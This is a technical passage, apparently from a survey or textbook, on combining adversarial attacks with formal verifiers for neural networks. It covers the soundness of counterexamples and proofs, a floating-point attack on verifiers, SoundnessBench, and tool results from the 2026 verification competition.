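### The full pipeline on an emergency brake

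Most of the single-input pipeline still works when the verifier is given a formula for the system. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied it to a car that brakes for an obstacle using camera images. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and followed each for up to 238 steps, or about 12 seconds.

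The procedure first simulates random trajectories from each cell and reruns any unsafe one in higher precision. For cells without a confirmed failure, it tries bounds, then splitting, and then a calculation that combines several steps. The last analysis works backwards from the collision states to show that the states the car can reach partway through do not lead to a collision.

| Analysis | Cells settled | Verdict |
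|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3,464 | violated |
| Step-by-step bounds | 2,208 | proved |
| Optimised bounds and splitting | 551 | proved |
| Several steps joined | 3 | proved |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | proved |

An earlier method had left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided. Deciding all 10,000 took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it spent on those 3,868. A violated cell may also contain safe trajectories.

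These proofs cover a simplified system, because verifiers can't be given a formula for a camera and a street. A generative network replaces the camera and produces an image for each distance. The proofs don't apply to real camera images that this network can't produce, and no formal result limits how much the network's images can differ from the camera's.

### Checking a graph of the policy

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, simplify much further. They replace both the policy and its environment with a graph built from recorded trajectories. The method has three stages:

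1. Build the graph. A clustering method called CAPS groups similar states into nodes. An edge from one node to another carries the share of recorded transitions that went that way. A separate network, the risk critic, estimates the future safety cost of each action.
2. Check the graph. Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models, tests a property such as "with probability at least 95%, the policy reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state". If the property fails, Storm returns a path through the graph as a counterexample.
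3. Search the real environment if Storm finds no violation. The search picks the riskiest states as starting points, favouring those on which an ensemble of networks signals that the recorded data are sparse. It uses gradients to alter these states, much as PGD alters an image, and runs the policy from the results.

Storm's calculation on the graph is rigorous, but the graph can overstate or understate the policy's risk. Suppose one node groups positions to the left and right of a narrow wall. All trajectories from start A pass on the left and reach the goal, while an equal number from start B pass on the right and crash. In the graph, both starts lead to a crash with probability 50%. Storm would report a path from A to a crash that no real trajectory follows, and would halve the true risk from B. Le and colleagues treat a violation found by Storm as certain proof that the policy is unsafe,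 but the path could be spurious unless someone has reproduced it with the real policy.

A pass is even weaker evidence. If 1% of a policy's trajectories end in a crash, a dataset of 100 trajectories has a 37% chance of containing no crashes, in which case Storm cannot find one in the graph. Even a perfect graph of this policy would pass, because the 95% property allows one failure in 20.

### What the guided search found

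Le and colleagues tested policies in three simulated environments. In Navigation2 and Maze, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In Dosing, the policy chooses an insulin dose every ten minutes for a day to keep a patient's glucose within a safe range. Each search could run up to 100 episodes. The baselines were a search that favours states rare in the data, and DRLFuzz, which favours risky states whether or not the data cover them.

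Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per environment. The guided search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either baseline. In Dosing, DRLFuzz found the most, 100. Measured by the average distance between trajectories, the guided search's violations were about twice as varied as DRLFuzz's in Dosing, but about half as varied in Maze and Navigation2.

Some of the 94 and 86 violations may be false alarms, because the search algorithm records a violation when the risk critic's estimate passes a threshold, not when the environment reports a failure. The search also needed only one episode to find its first violation in every environment, and DRLFuzz needed one or two. These policies evidently fail easily from risky states, and how much the guidance helped is hard to tell without a baseline of random starts. In Dosing, some violations lay extremely far from the recorded data.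 Le and colleagues count this as novelty, but the altered states may also be ones that no patient would ever be in.

Two further experiments show that a pass on the graph is weak evidence about the policy. When Le and colleagues replaced CAPS with k-means, a standard clustering method, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in Maze or Dosing. The policies were the same, so those in Maze and Dosing passed only because the graph had changed. CAPS itself kept the policy's action in 83% of the nodes in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and 37% in Dosing.

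In the second experiment, they added a shield, which switches to a more cautious policy when the critic's estimate is high. Storm then found no violations in Maze or Navigation2, while the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. The search was designed for cases where Storm finds no violations, and this is the only test of such a case, since Storm had already found violations in all the unshielded policies.

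### The guarantee and its assumptions

Le and colleagues state a guarantee in the style of "probably approximately correct" learning, which allows a small chance of error. If V is the set of violations that Storm and the search have found, then

P(some trajectory τ of the policy is unsafe and τ ∉ V) ≤ δ.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe trajectory either appears in the graph or begins in a node marked as high-risk.
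- The risk critic's error is at most ε_r for every state and action.
- The ensemble gives high uncertainty to states and actions unlike the recorded data, with a probability of failure of at most δ.

The experiments do not establish either assumption. The first rules out the most damaging kind of abstraction error, a failure that the graph omits and does not mark as risky. The second requires a bound on a trained network's error over a continuous space, which test data cannot provide.

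The conclusion is also too strong as written, because no finite search can put every unsafe trajectory in V. In a continuous environment there are infinitely many of them, since a slightly different start usually leads to a similar crash. The claim is more plausible if it means that the method finds at least one violation when any exist, but the bound doesn't depend on the number of episodes, so it would be the same after one episode as after 100. δ is therefore not a measured probability that the policy is safe.

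### A stand-in network learned from simulations

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Kundu, Gon and Ray, also replaces the system with a learned model, but uses the model only to find candidate counterexamples. Their tool, FlexiFal, simulates many random trajectories and trains a ReLU network on them. The network takes the starting state, the sequence of external inputs and a time, and predicts the state at that time. One evaluation of the network therefore replaces a whole simulation, and finding an unsafe trajectory becomes a search for a single network input whose predicted state is unsafe.

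FlexiFal can attack this stand-in through DNNF or pass it to a verifier. It then simulates each counterexample on the original system. If the original system stays safe, FlexiFal excludes that counterexample and searches again, for up to an hour. Unlike counterexample-guided refinement, this does not make the stand-in more accurate. If the search finds nothing, FlexiFal reports failure.

The tool found violations in 14 of 37 problems this way. It could not handle another 13 because their properties involve more than avoiding a fixed set of states, so 14 of 24 is the fairer figure. PGD was the fastest attack and succeeded on all 14, while nnenum, the fastest verifier, succeeded on 11. The table shows six of the problems, with ten runs each. "Spurious" is the largest number of rounds that a successful run needed to remove spurious counterexamples.

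| Problem | Random simulations that fail | PGD successes | PGD spurious | nnenum successes | nnenum spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks 1 | 0.32% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Oscillator 3 | 0.41% | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Navigation 1 | 0.003% | 5 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Navigation 2 | 0.07% | 7 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Navigation 3 | 2.77% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cruise control | 0% | 10 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The stand-in led PGD to at least one false violation on seven of the 14 problems PGD solved, and led nnenum to at least one on four of the 11 it solved. The true rates may be higher, because these figures leave out runs that never found a real violation. Each false violation took only one simulation to detect. On the cruise-control problem, random simulation found no failures, while PGD found one in half a second.

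Kundu and colleagues also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree that predicts how close each trajectory comes to violating the property. FlexiFal takes the branch predicted to come closest to a violation and simulates random trajectories that meet that branch's conditions. This found violations in 33 of the 37 problems, including 23 of the 24 that the network could attempt. The reported search times for the networks leave out training, which took between 0.1 and 4.3 hours. The tree's times include training, and most were under two minutes.

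The network's advantage is that engineers can reuse it for new properties of the same system. On the first two-tanks problem, nnenum took 2 seconds and the tree took 7, so engineers would have to check about 3,000 similar properties to make up for the 4.3 hours of training.

### Proofs that reach the real system

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) checks ordinary control software, which may take a different branch at every step. With three branches and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences. RampoNN uses a neural model of the physical system to bound the system's behavior over whole groups of sequences, discards the groups it proves safe and searches the rest with a conventional attack. In two case studies, this cut the time needed to find violations by up to 98%. The proofs apply to the real system only if the difference between it and the model is limited,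 and RampoNN assumes such a limit for each step.

The shortcut is sound only if the assumed error limit is correct, and measuring the error on test simulations does not prove that it is. Small errors can also add up over time. If each step can be off by 0.01, the prediction can be off by 1 after 100 steps, even in a system that does not amplify errors.

Engineers can use a certificate instead of following trajectories. They choose a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe one, then prove that a single step from anywhere in the set ends inside it. By induction, the system never leaves the set. This guarantee has no time limit. By contrast, *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, notes that step-by-step verifiers can cover only a finite number of steps because their errors compound.

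The certificate condition concerns only one step, so the single-input pipeline applies again if the verifier has a reliable formula for the system's motion. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN for such proofs and describe how to train a controller and its certificate together, using counterexamples to correct both. A counterexample is a single state from which the next step leaves the chosen set. It means the certificate is wrong, but the controller may still be safe, because the trajectory from that state may never reach an unsafe state.

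## Checking that counterexamples and proofs are real

Rounding and software bugs can produce false counterexamples as well as false proofs. Counterexamples are the easier of the two to check.

### Three checks on a counterexample

1. Is the input inside the original box? Some tools search a rescaled box, and converting the result back can move it slightly outside.
2. Does the original network fail on it? Verifiers often merge layers, add layers or convert the network to another format. The check should use the network that engineers will deploy, not the verifier's copy.
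3. Does the network still fail at a different numerical precision, and in every program that will run it?

Rounding alone can cause the first check to fail. Suppose the upper limit of a coordinate is 0.6. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 0.6 exactly, and the nearest value is about 0.60000002. An attack that pushes the coordinate to this value produces an input just outside the box. Using the next lower 32-bit value as the limit avoids the problem.

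The first two checks take one evaluation of the network, and skipping them can lead to many incorrect results. In the 2026 competition, Agate had 955 incorrect results. Its developer reported that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples had made them invalid.

The third check matters because computers round after every operation, so the result depends on the order of operations, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains. For example, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent 16,777,217, so it rounds 16,777,216 + 1 to 16,777,216. Computing 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gives 0, but adding the two ones first gives 2. If this sum were a margin, the same input would be a counterexample in one program but not in another.

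If the programs' results differ by 0.00001, a margin of −0.3 leaves little doubt about the verdict. At a margin of −0.000001, the verdict depends on the software, and an engineer should report that it does.

### Tolerances and the 2026 rule

Accepting inputs slightly outside the box to allow for rounding changes the property being checked. In the two-neuron example with c = 2.00001, the smallest margin in the box is 0.00001, so the property holds. A checker that accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the box would accept (1.0001, 0), where the margin is −0.00019. If one tool proved the property and another returned this input, the checker would mark both answers correct.

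According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier competitions allowed a tolerance of this kind. In 2026 the organisers required every input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks stored in a common file format, and applied these rules:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Points | Can refute another tool's proof |
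|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | Meets the description of a failure exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Inside the box | Meets it only within 10⁻⁴ | 10 | No |
| Inside the box | Misses it by more than 10⁻⁴ | −150 | No |
| Outside the box | Any | −150 | No |

In the example, the input (1, 0) is inside the box and has a margin of 0.00001, so it is within 0.0001 of a failure. A tool that submitted it as a counterexample would earn full points even though the property holds, and a tool that proved the property would also keep its points. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. Running every check on the same software makes the verdicts reproducible, but the reference run also rounds, so an input very close to the boundary might get a different verdict in another setup.

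### An attack on proofs through rounding

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on the mixed-integer formulation. The attack has three steps:

1. Take an image that the verifier has proved robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
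2. Use the verifier to find an input in the box around the darkened image where the margin is almost as low as possible.
3. Change small patches of this input at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep each change that lowers the margin.

The changes in step 3 would hardly affect the margin in exact arithmetic, but they alter the rounding errors, which can make the computed margin negative.

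Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images, a mix of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with five ways of computing the network's convolution layers. They found adversarial inputs in 82 of the 320 cases. With the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, they found them for 32 of the 64 images, compared with 8 to 18 for each of the other methods. In 18 cases, the input from step 2 made the network fail without any random changes.

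Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove. Few ordinary test images are likely to lie that close to the edge, so these results don't mean that a quarter of all proofs are wrong. The danger is greatest when an attacker can choose the image.

Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about the darkened images. But Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN too by designing a network themselves. One neuron in it never turns on in exact arithmetic, although its input can come arbitrarily close to the threshold. CROWN therefore proved the network robust, but rounding errors turned the neuron on and changed the predicted class.

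Jia and Rinard warn that a network can amplify rounding errors, so proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for ε = 0.09999 guarantees nothing. In their own design, multiplying the scores by 10 million would make the errors as large as ordinary scores.

### What sound floating-point verification covers

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It must also allow for rounding in the deployed network, which depends on how that network runs. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to Winograd convolution or to a lower-precision chip can invalidate a proof. They recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which ways of running the network their proofs cover.

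Support for sound floating-point arithmetic is still limited. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but make no such claim for graphics processors, where most of the fastest verifiers run. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* introduces JET, a solver that does sound interval arithmetic on graphics processors. The paper's preliminary experiments also found unsound results in several leading verifiers.

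Another option is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised model of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general-purpose software verifiers for this task. These tools can account for the program's actual arithmetic, but they don't scale well to large networks.

Engineers can also change the network so that rounding errors no longer matter. Suppose every product of a weight and a neuron's value is a multiple of 0.01, and the total rounding error in a sum is below 0.005. If the computed sum is 3.1204, the exact sum must be 3.12, so rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the error. Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about training and verifying such quantised networks than ordinary ones.

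### Using an attack to test a verifier

A single valid counterexample refutes a claimed proof, so every attack on a "proved" property also tests the verifier. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input. *DelBugV* (2023) describes running the network on that input to determine which verifier is wrong. If the output violates the property, the other verifier's proof is wrong; otherwise, the reported violation is. The DelBugV tool then shrinks the network while preserving the verifier's error, which makes the bug easier to find.

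This test works only if someone finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could find a violation. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver.

The same benchmark showed a similar pattern in 2026. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the lack of counterexamples is weak evidence that they are.

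### SoundnessBench

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *SoundnessBench* by planting counterexamples that attacks rarely find. They trained 26 small networks on random two-class data and planted ten counterexamples in each network, all in separate boxes.

Each planted input lies near a corner of its box, with every coordinate moved by 98% to 100% of ε. The network must learn to misclassify the planted input but classify other inputs in the box correctly, and these goals conflict. Training raises the wrong class's score on the planted input only until it leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find. Training also uses PGD to find other failures in the box and corrects them. Training only on the newest failures tended to bring back older ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept the failures from the last 300 rounds.

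Zhou and colleagues then attacked each box with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On two networks, they also measured the distance from the planted counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input. It averaged 0.00026 on the first network, where the boxes extended 0.5 from their centres, and 0.00073 on the second, where they extended 0.2.

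Any proof for one of these 206 boxes must be false. The table shows the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages.

| Verifier | False proofs | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
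| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh networks and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and silently returned wrong bounds when it didn't. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the Gurobi solver. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have exposed the pooling bug, because both could return the same false proof.

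Finding no false proofs from a verifier is weaker evidence about its soundness than finding one, because a verifier that often times out or proves little has few chances to produce a false proof. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the boxes without planted counterexamples, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN when splitting neurons. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou also did not support the vision transformers.

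The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems on two networks. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find violations, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45, and Vibecheck, a tool from Stony Brook University, found 39. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, so Vibecheck's result is the more independent evidence that current tools can find counterexamples that plain PGD misses.

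NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers on this benchmark and α,β-CROWN gave one. The published results don't show whether these were false proofs or invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers on any benchmark in the competition's main track, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

Another 2026 benchmark, SAT ReLU, also has known answers. It turns logical formulas into networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. Half of its 100 problems have no counterexample, so the benchmark can expose false violations as well as false proofs. It is a weaker test for false proofs because its counterexamples are easy to find. Several low-ranked tools found all 50. The organisers plan to consider using known answers to judge results in future competitions.

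### Comparing sampled runs with the verifier's bounds

A verifier can have a bug even if its final verdict is correct. ACT includes a check for such bugs, based on a method Liu and Sui published in 2026. The check runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the resulting values with the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong, even if no counterexample exists.

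In the two-neuron example, the first neuron's input x₁ + x₂ ranges from −2 to 2. If a bug produced the limits −1 and 1, a sample at (0.8, 0.7) would expose it, because the sum there is 1.5. A quarter of the inputs in the box would also expose it, so 20 random samples would miss the bug only 0.3% of the time. If the wrong limits were −1.99 and 1.99, only one input in 40,000 would expose the error. An attack that pushed the neuron's value as high as possible would find the error much faster than random sampling.

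This comparison can find errors but can't prove that there are none. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a program that tries to prove a verifier's bounding rules correct. If a proof fails, ProveSound returns values describing a network for which the rule is incorrect. Like the machine-checked proof of VERAPAK's partitioning, such a proof covers only one component of a verifier, so a mistake elsewhere could still produce a false verdict.

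Some verifiers also output a proof that a separate, smaller program can check, so only that program has to be correct for the proof to be trusted. Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods for this work only with particular verifiers. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Counterexamples far from realistic inputs

A counterexample can pass every check and still be of little practical interest. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues point out in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that a domain expert may not consider it an error. For example, if the allowed changes are large enough to turn a handwritten 4 into a 9, a classifier that answers "9" may be right.

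The counterexample still refutes the property as written, so the remedy is to change the property. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, did this by restricting the search to inputs that resemble the training data. Their method, DFV, has three steps:

1. Train a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers into an image like those in the training data.
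2. Attach the generative model to the front of the network being tested.
3. Run an attack or a verifier on a box of these short lists instead of a box of images.

Existing tools can handle the combined network, as they do in the bias-field benchmark. Toledo and colleagues tested DFV with seven attack and verification tools and 93 generative models, on a clothing classifier and the drone controller DroNet. The counterexamples were much closer to the training data, both visually and by standard similarity measures. Verifiers could also prove some properties, though scaling was difficult. Tools can now handle small networks of this kind. Six of them settled all 72 problems in a 2026 competition benchmark that joins a generative model to a digit classifier.

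The main objection is that the generative model may be wrong. An attack needs a model that produces only realistic inputs, while a proof needs one that produces every realistic input. A learned model guarantees neither. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexamples are realistic only to the extent that the model is accurate. They also describe a common trade-off between two families of generative models. GANs tend to produce sharp images but miss many kinds of input, while VAEs cover more kinds but produce blurry images.

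The numbers fed to the generative model normally follow a bell curve, and DFV lets each one range up to c standard deviations from the average. With 20 numbers and c = 5, the resulting box includes all but about one in 87,000 of the lists the model would normally receive. But its corners are 22 standard deviations from the centre, where the model has had almost no training. PGD often ends up in corners, so it may return unrealistic images even with DFV.

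Whether counterexamples should be realistic depends on the threat. For accidental failures, such as a drone misreading an ordinary street, counterexamples near the training data are more useful. An attacker who can alter individual pixels doesn't have to stay near the training data, so the original box is the right region to check for that threat.

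## Comparing the combined pipeline with an attack or a verifier alone

Once every counterexample and proof has passed these checks, an engineer can count how many test inputs the attack and the verifier each resolve, and how many remain unresolved.

### What to report

A robustness report should count violated, proved and undecided cases separately, because an attack can add only to the first count. It should also give the time to each kind of verdict separately, because an average over all cases would mostly reflect how many were violated and how long the time limit was. In the 2026 competition, for example, α,β-CROWN found each of its 33 counterexamples for two CIFAR-100 classifiers in 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, but its proofs typically took about 20 seconds.

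For a classifier, the counts also give lower and upper bounds on its robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and at which it is locally robust. Robust accuracy is at least the verified accuracy, which is the share with a proof. It is at most the accuracy under attack, which is the share that the network labels correctly and for which nobody has found a counterexample. The difference between the bounds is the undecided share, which shrinks when a new counterexample lowers the upper bound or a new proof raises the lower one.

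### One test set, tested three ways

In an invented example, a network correctly labels 90 of 100 test images. It is robust at 60 of these and has counterexamples for the other 30, but the engineers testing it don't know this.

The attack takes 2 seconds per image and finds 27 counterexamples. The verifier alone proves 50 of the 60 true properties in 20 seconds each. It also finds 20 counterexamples in 40 seconds each by testing relaxation witnesses, and reaches its 300-second limit on the remaining 20 images. When the attack runs first, the verifier finds one counterexample that the attack missed.

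| Measure | Attack alone | Verifier alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Proved | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Undecided | 63 | 20 | 12 |
| Accuracy under attack | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| Verified accuracy | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Total time | 3 minutes | 130 minutes | 80 minutes |

Adding the attack to the verifier produces no extra proofs, but it narrows the gap from 20 points to 12 and saves 50 minutes, mostly on eight images for which the verifier alone would have reached its time limit without an answer.

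One way to measure each method's contribution is to count the verdicts lost by removing it. Removing the attack loses 8 verdicts, and removing the verifier loses 51. This count doesn't include the time the attack saves on the 19 counterexamples that both methods can find.

The balance between violations and proofs depends heavily on the networks. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers at the same perturbation size. On the ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of the three GPU verifiers settled 2,308 of 2,500 problems, with 128 violations and 2,180 proofs. On the ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, at least one of them settled 2,364 of 2,500, with 2,262 violations and 102 proofs. Because an attack can only find violations, it could have supplied at most 6% of the verdicts on the digit networks,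 but up to 96% on the CIFAR-10 networks.

### How the competition turns verdicts into points

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. On each benchmark, a tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers divide its total by the best tool's total and multiply by 100. A tool with a negative total gets zero.

Ladner and colleagues' per-benchmark results show how much one wrong answer can lower a tool's score. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN answered 59 of 60 problems correctly and one incorrectly, for 590 − 150 = 440 points. Vibecheck answered only 53 but made no mistakes, for 530 points. These totals gave Vibecheck a score of 100 and α,β-CROWN a score of 83.

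NeuralSAT lost more. It scored zero on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, after giving 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89 on the benchmark and finished third overall instead of fourth.

The penalty doesn't deter false proofs that nobody can refute, and a bug can even make a verifier look better. In the original SoundnessBench experiments by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN had its highest proof rate on the average-pooling networks, where its bounds were wrong. It reported proofs for 75% of those networks' boxes without planted counterexamples.

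Dividing each tool's points by the best tool's points gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. SuperSimple earned 50 points for six counterexamples on a benchmark with 12 problems, and 76 points for 823 correct answers on safeNLP. Raw counts are better than these scores for judging what an attack or a proof method contributes, though the scores are useful for ranking tools.

### SuperSimple: PGD, then bounds without splitting

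Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the case. It came ninth of 13 tools, and SobolBox, which only searches for violations, came twelfth. The table compares both with α,β-CROWN, giving violations first and proofs second. A dash means the results list no score for the tool on that benchmark.

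| Benchmark | SuperSimple | SobolBox | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 38 / 54 | 42 / 115 | 47 / 139 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1 / 14 | 1 / 59 | 1 / 59 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 662 / 161 | 203 / 0 | 662 / 418 |
| Malware classifiers | 29 / 120 | – | 29 / 121 |
| CORA image classifiers | 126 / 21 | – | 127 / 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 / 0 | – | 33 / 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 / 0 | – | 38 / 139 |
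| SoundnessBench | 0 / 11 | – | 45 / 14 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 1,007 / 544 | 355 / 204 | 1,182 / 1,982 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The 85% understates what PGD can do, because SuperSimple settled no instances on eight of the benchmarks. On the other 16, it found 1,007 violations and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples meant to evade PGD, accounts for 45 of that 80-violation gap, and SAT ReLU, the benchmark made from logical formulas, accounts for 16. On the remaining 14 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 98% as many violations as α,β-CROWN (973 compared with 992).

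The sentence classifiers account for two thirds of SuperSimple's violations, but leaving them out only lowers the 98% to 94%. The gap is much wider for proofs, where SuperSimple completed 544 on the same 16 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN completed 1,607. The full verifier therefore adds mostly proofs to what PGD and bounds without splitting can find, at least on benchmarks without hidden counterexamples.

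α,β-CROWN found 47 violations on ACAS Xu, nine more than SuperSimple, but the extra ones did not necessarily come from branch and bound. It needed about half a second or less for each of the 47, so it probably found the extra ones with a larger batch of PGD starts.

The proof counts are not directly comparable either, because SuperSimple ran on a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, while α,β-CROWN used a GPU. α,β-CROWN proved some CIFAR-100 properties in under three seconds, which suggests they needed little or no splitting. SuperSimple proved none of them, perhaps because α-CROWN runs too slowly without a GPU to finish within the 100-second limit.

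The simpler tool, SuperSimple, was sometimes faster. On three violated properties in a benchmark of networks trained to be easy to verify, it found counterexamples in 1.6 to 2.8 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 17 to 56 seconds. Kaulen intended the baseline to reveal such unnecessary overhead. The competition gives no points for speed, so these delays didn't affect the ranking.

SuperSimple also gave 14 wrong answers, all on SAT ReLU. Its 65 correct answers there would have earned 65 points, but the penalties reduced its score to zero.

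### SobolBox: search alone

SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It first tests inputs from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly through the input region than random sampling does. If none is a counterexample, it starts optimisers from the most promising points to find the lowest and highest value of each output. It also searches for counterexamples near the optima.

SobolBox reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. This is unsound because the true range may be wider. SobolBox is treating U, an upper bound on the smallest margin, as if it were a lower bound. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

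The competition still awarded points for unsound "proofs", which earned SobolBox about half of its 450.8 points. It scored 100 on two benchmarks whose networks have two and four inputs. Most of the unsound verdicts were probably correct, since α,β-CROWN proved at least as many properties on nearly every benchmark concerned. A thorough search of a box with few inputs may well find a counterexample if there is one.

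SobolBox gave two wrong answers on a benchmark of image generators with five inputs. It found 10 violations and the leading tools found 12, so it probably reported the other two properties as proved. The penalty for the wrong answers cancelled the credit for 19 correct answers on that benchmark. Without the penalty, SobolBox would have come eleventh.

Searching without the network's gradient also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, SobolBox found four more violations than SuperSimple. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30, it found 203 to SuperSimple's 662, although the 20-second limit may have hurt SobolBox more.

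Search alone wasn't always faster. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox typically took about 66 seconds to report that a property held, without formally proving it, while α,β-CROWN usually needed one to two seconds for an actual proof. When the property holds, a search has no natural stopping point, whereas a verifier can stop as soon as its lower bound is positive.

### Switching the attack off in one tool

These tools differ in hardware, settings and code as well as method. A fairer test would run one verifier twice on the same problems, once with its initial attack and once without. No published experiment appears to do this for a complete verifier on the competition benchmarks. The closest is the comparison by Deshmukh, Savin and Arya described earlier, but they used α-CROWN, which can't report violations by itself.

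*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports runs of α,β-CROWN on four sets of problems for larger networks, which are CIFAR and TinyImageNet classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. PGD ran first and found a counterexample in every violated case, so branch and bound never had to find one. The runs don't show how many of those cases branch and bound would have settled by itself, or how long it would have taken.

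*GEAR* (2026) describes a related experiment that separates the search from the proof, though for general nonlinear optimisation problems rather than neural network verification. Its solver uses the same kind of bounds and input splitting as a verifier. A problem counts as solved only if the solver finds both a good point and a lower bound proving that no point is much better.

The solver's first version used only bounds, splitting and PGD, and it solved no problems. PGD reached the best possible value on 56 of the 95 problems without constraints, but the program didn't keep the points it found. With better ways of finding points, the solver had an optimal point for 471 problems but had solved only 269, so the number solved understated what the search had achieved. The remaining additions raised the number solved to 421 but produced only seven more optimal points, so they mainly helped the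 solver prove that points it already had were optimal.

### How benchmark selection hides the cheap steps

People who build benchmarks often remove easy cases so that the rest can distinguish between good verifiers. This removes the cases that attacks and fast bounds settle.

To build the vision transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image for which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found a counterexample, and every image that a method like CROWN could easily verify. They then drew 100 images at random for each of two networks. In 2026, no tool found a violation on this benchmark. Attacks look useless there because the team had already removed the images that PGD could break.

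For CIFAR-100, the team removed the cases that basic CROWN could prove and kept about 18% with counterexamples, to help expose unsound verifiers. They filtered TinyImageNet similarly. SuperSimple's results are consistent with this selection, as it found 33 violations on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet but completed no proofs on either. On the CORA image classifiers, whose description mentions no such filter, it settled 147 of 180 problems.

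Other ways of choosing benchmark instances also put attacks at a disadvantage. The designers of a power-grid benchmark adjusted the size of the perturbations until simple PGD no longer found counterexamples easily. On that benchmark, SuperSimple found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found six and even SobolBox found three.

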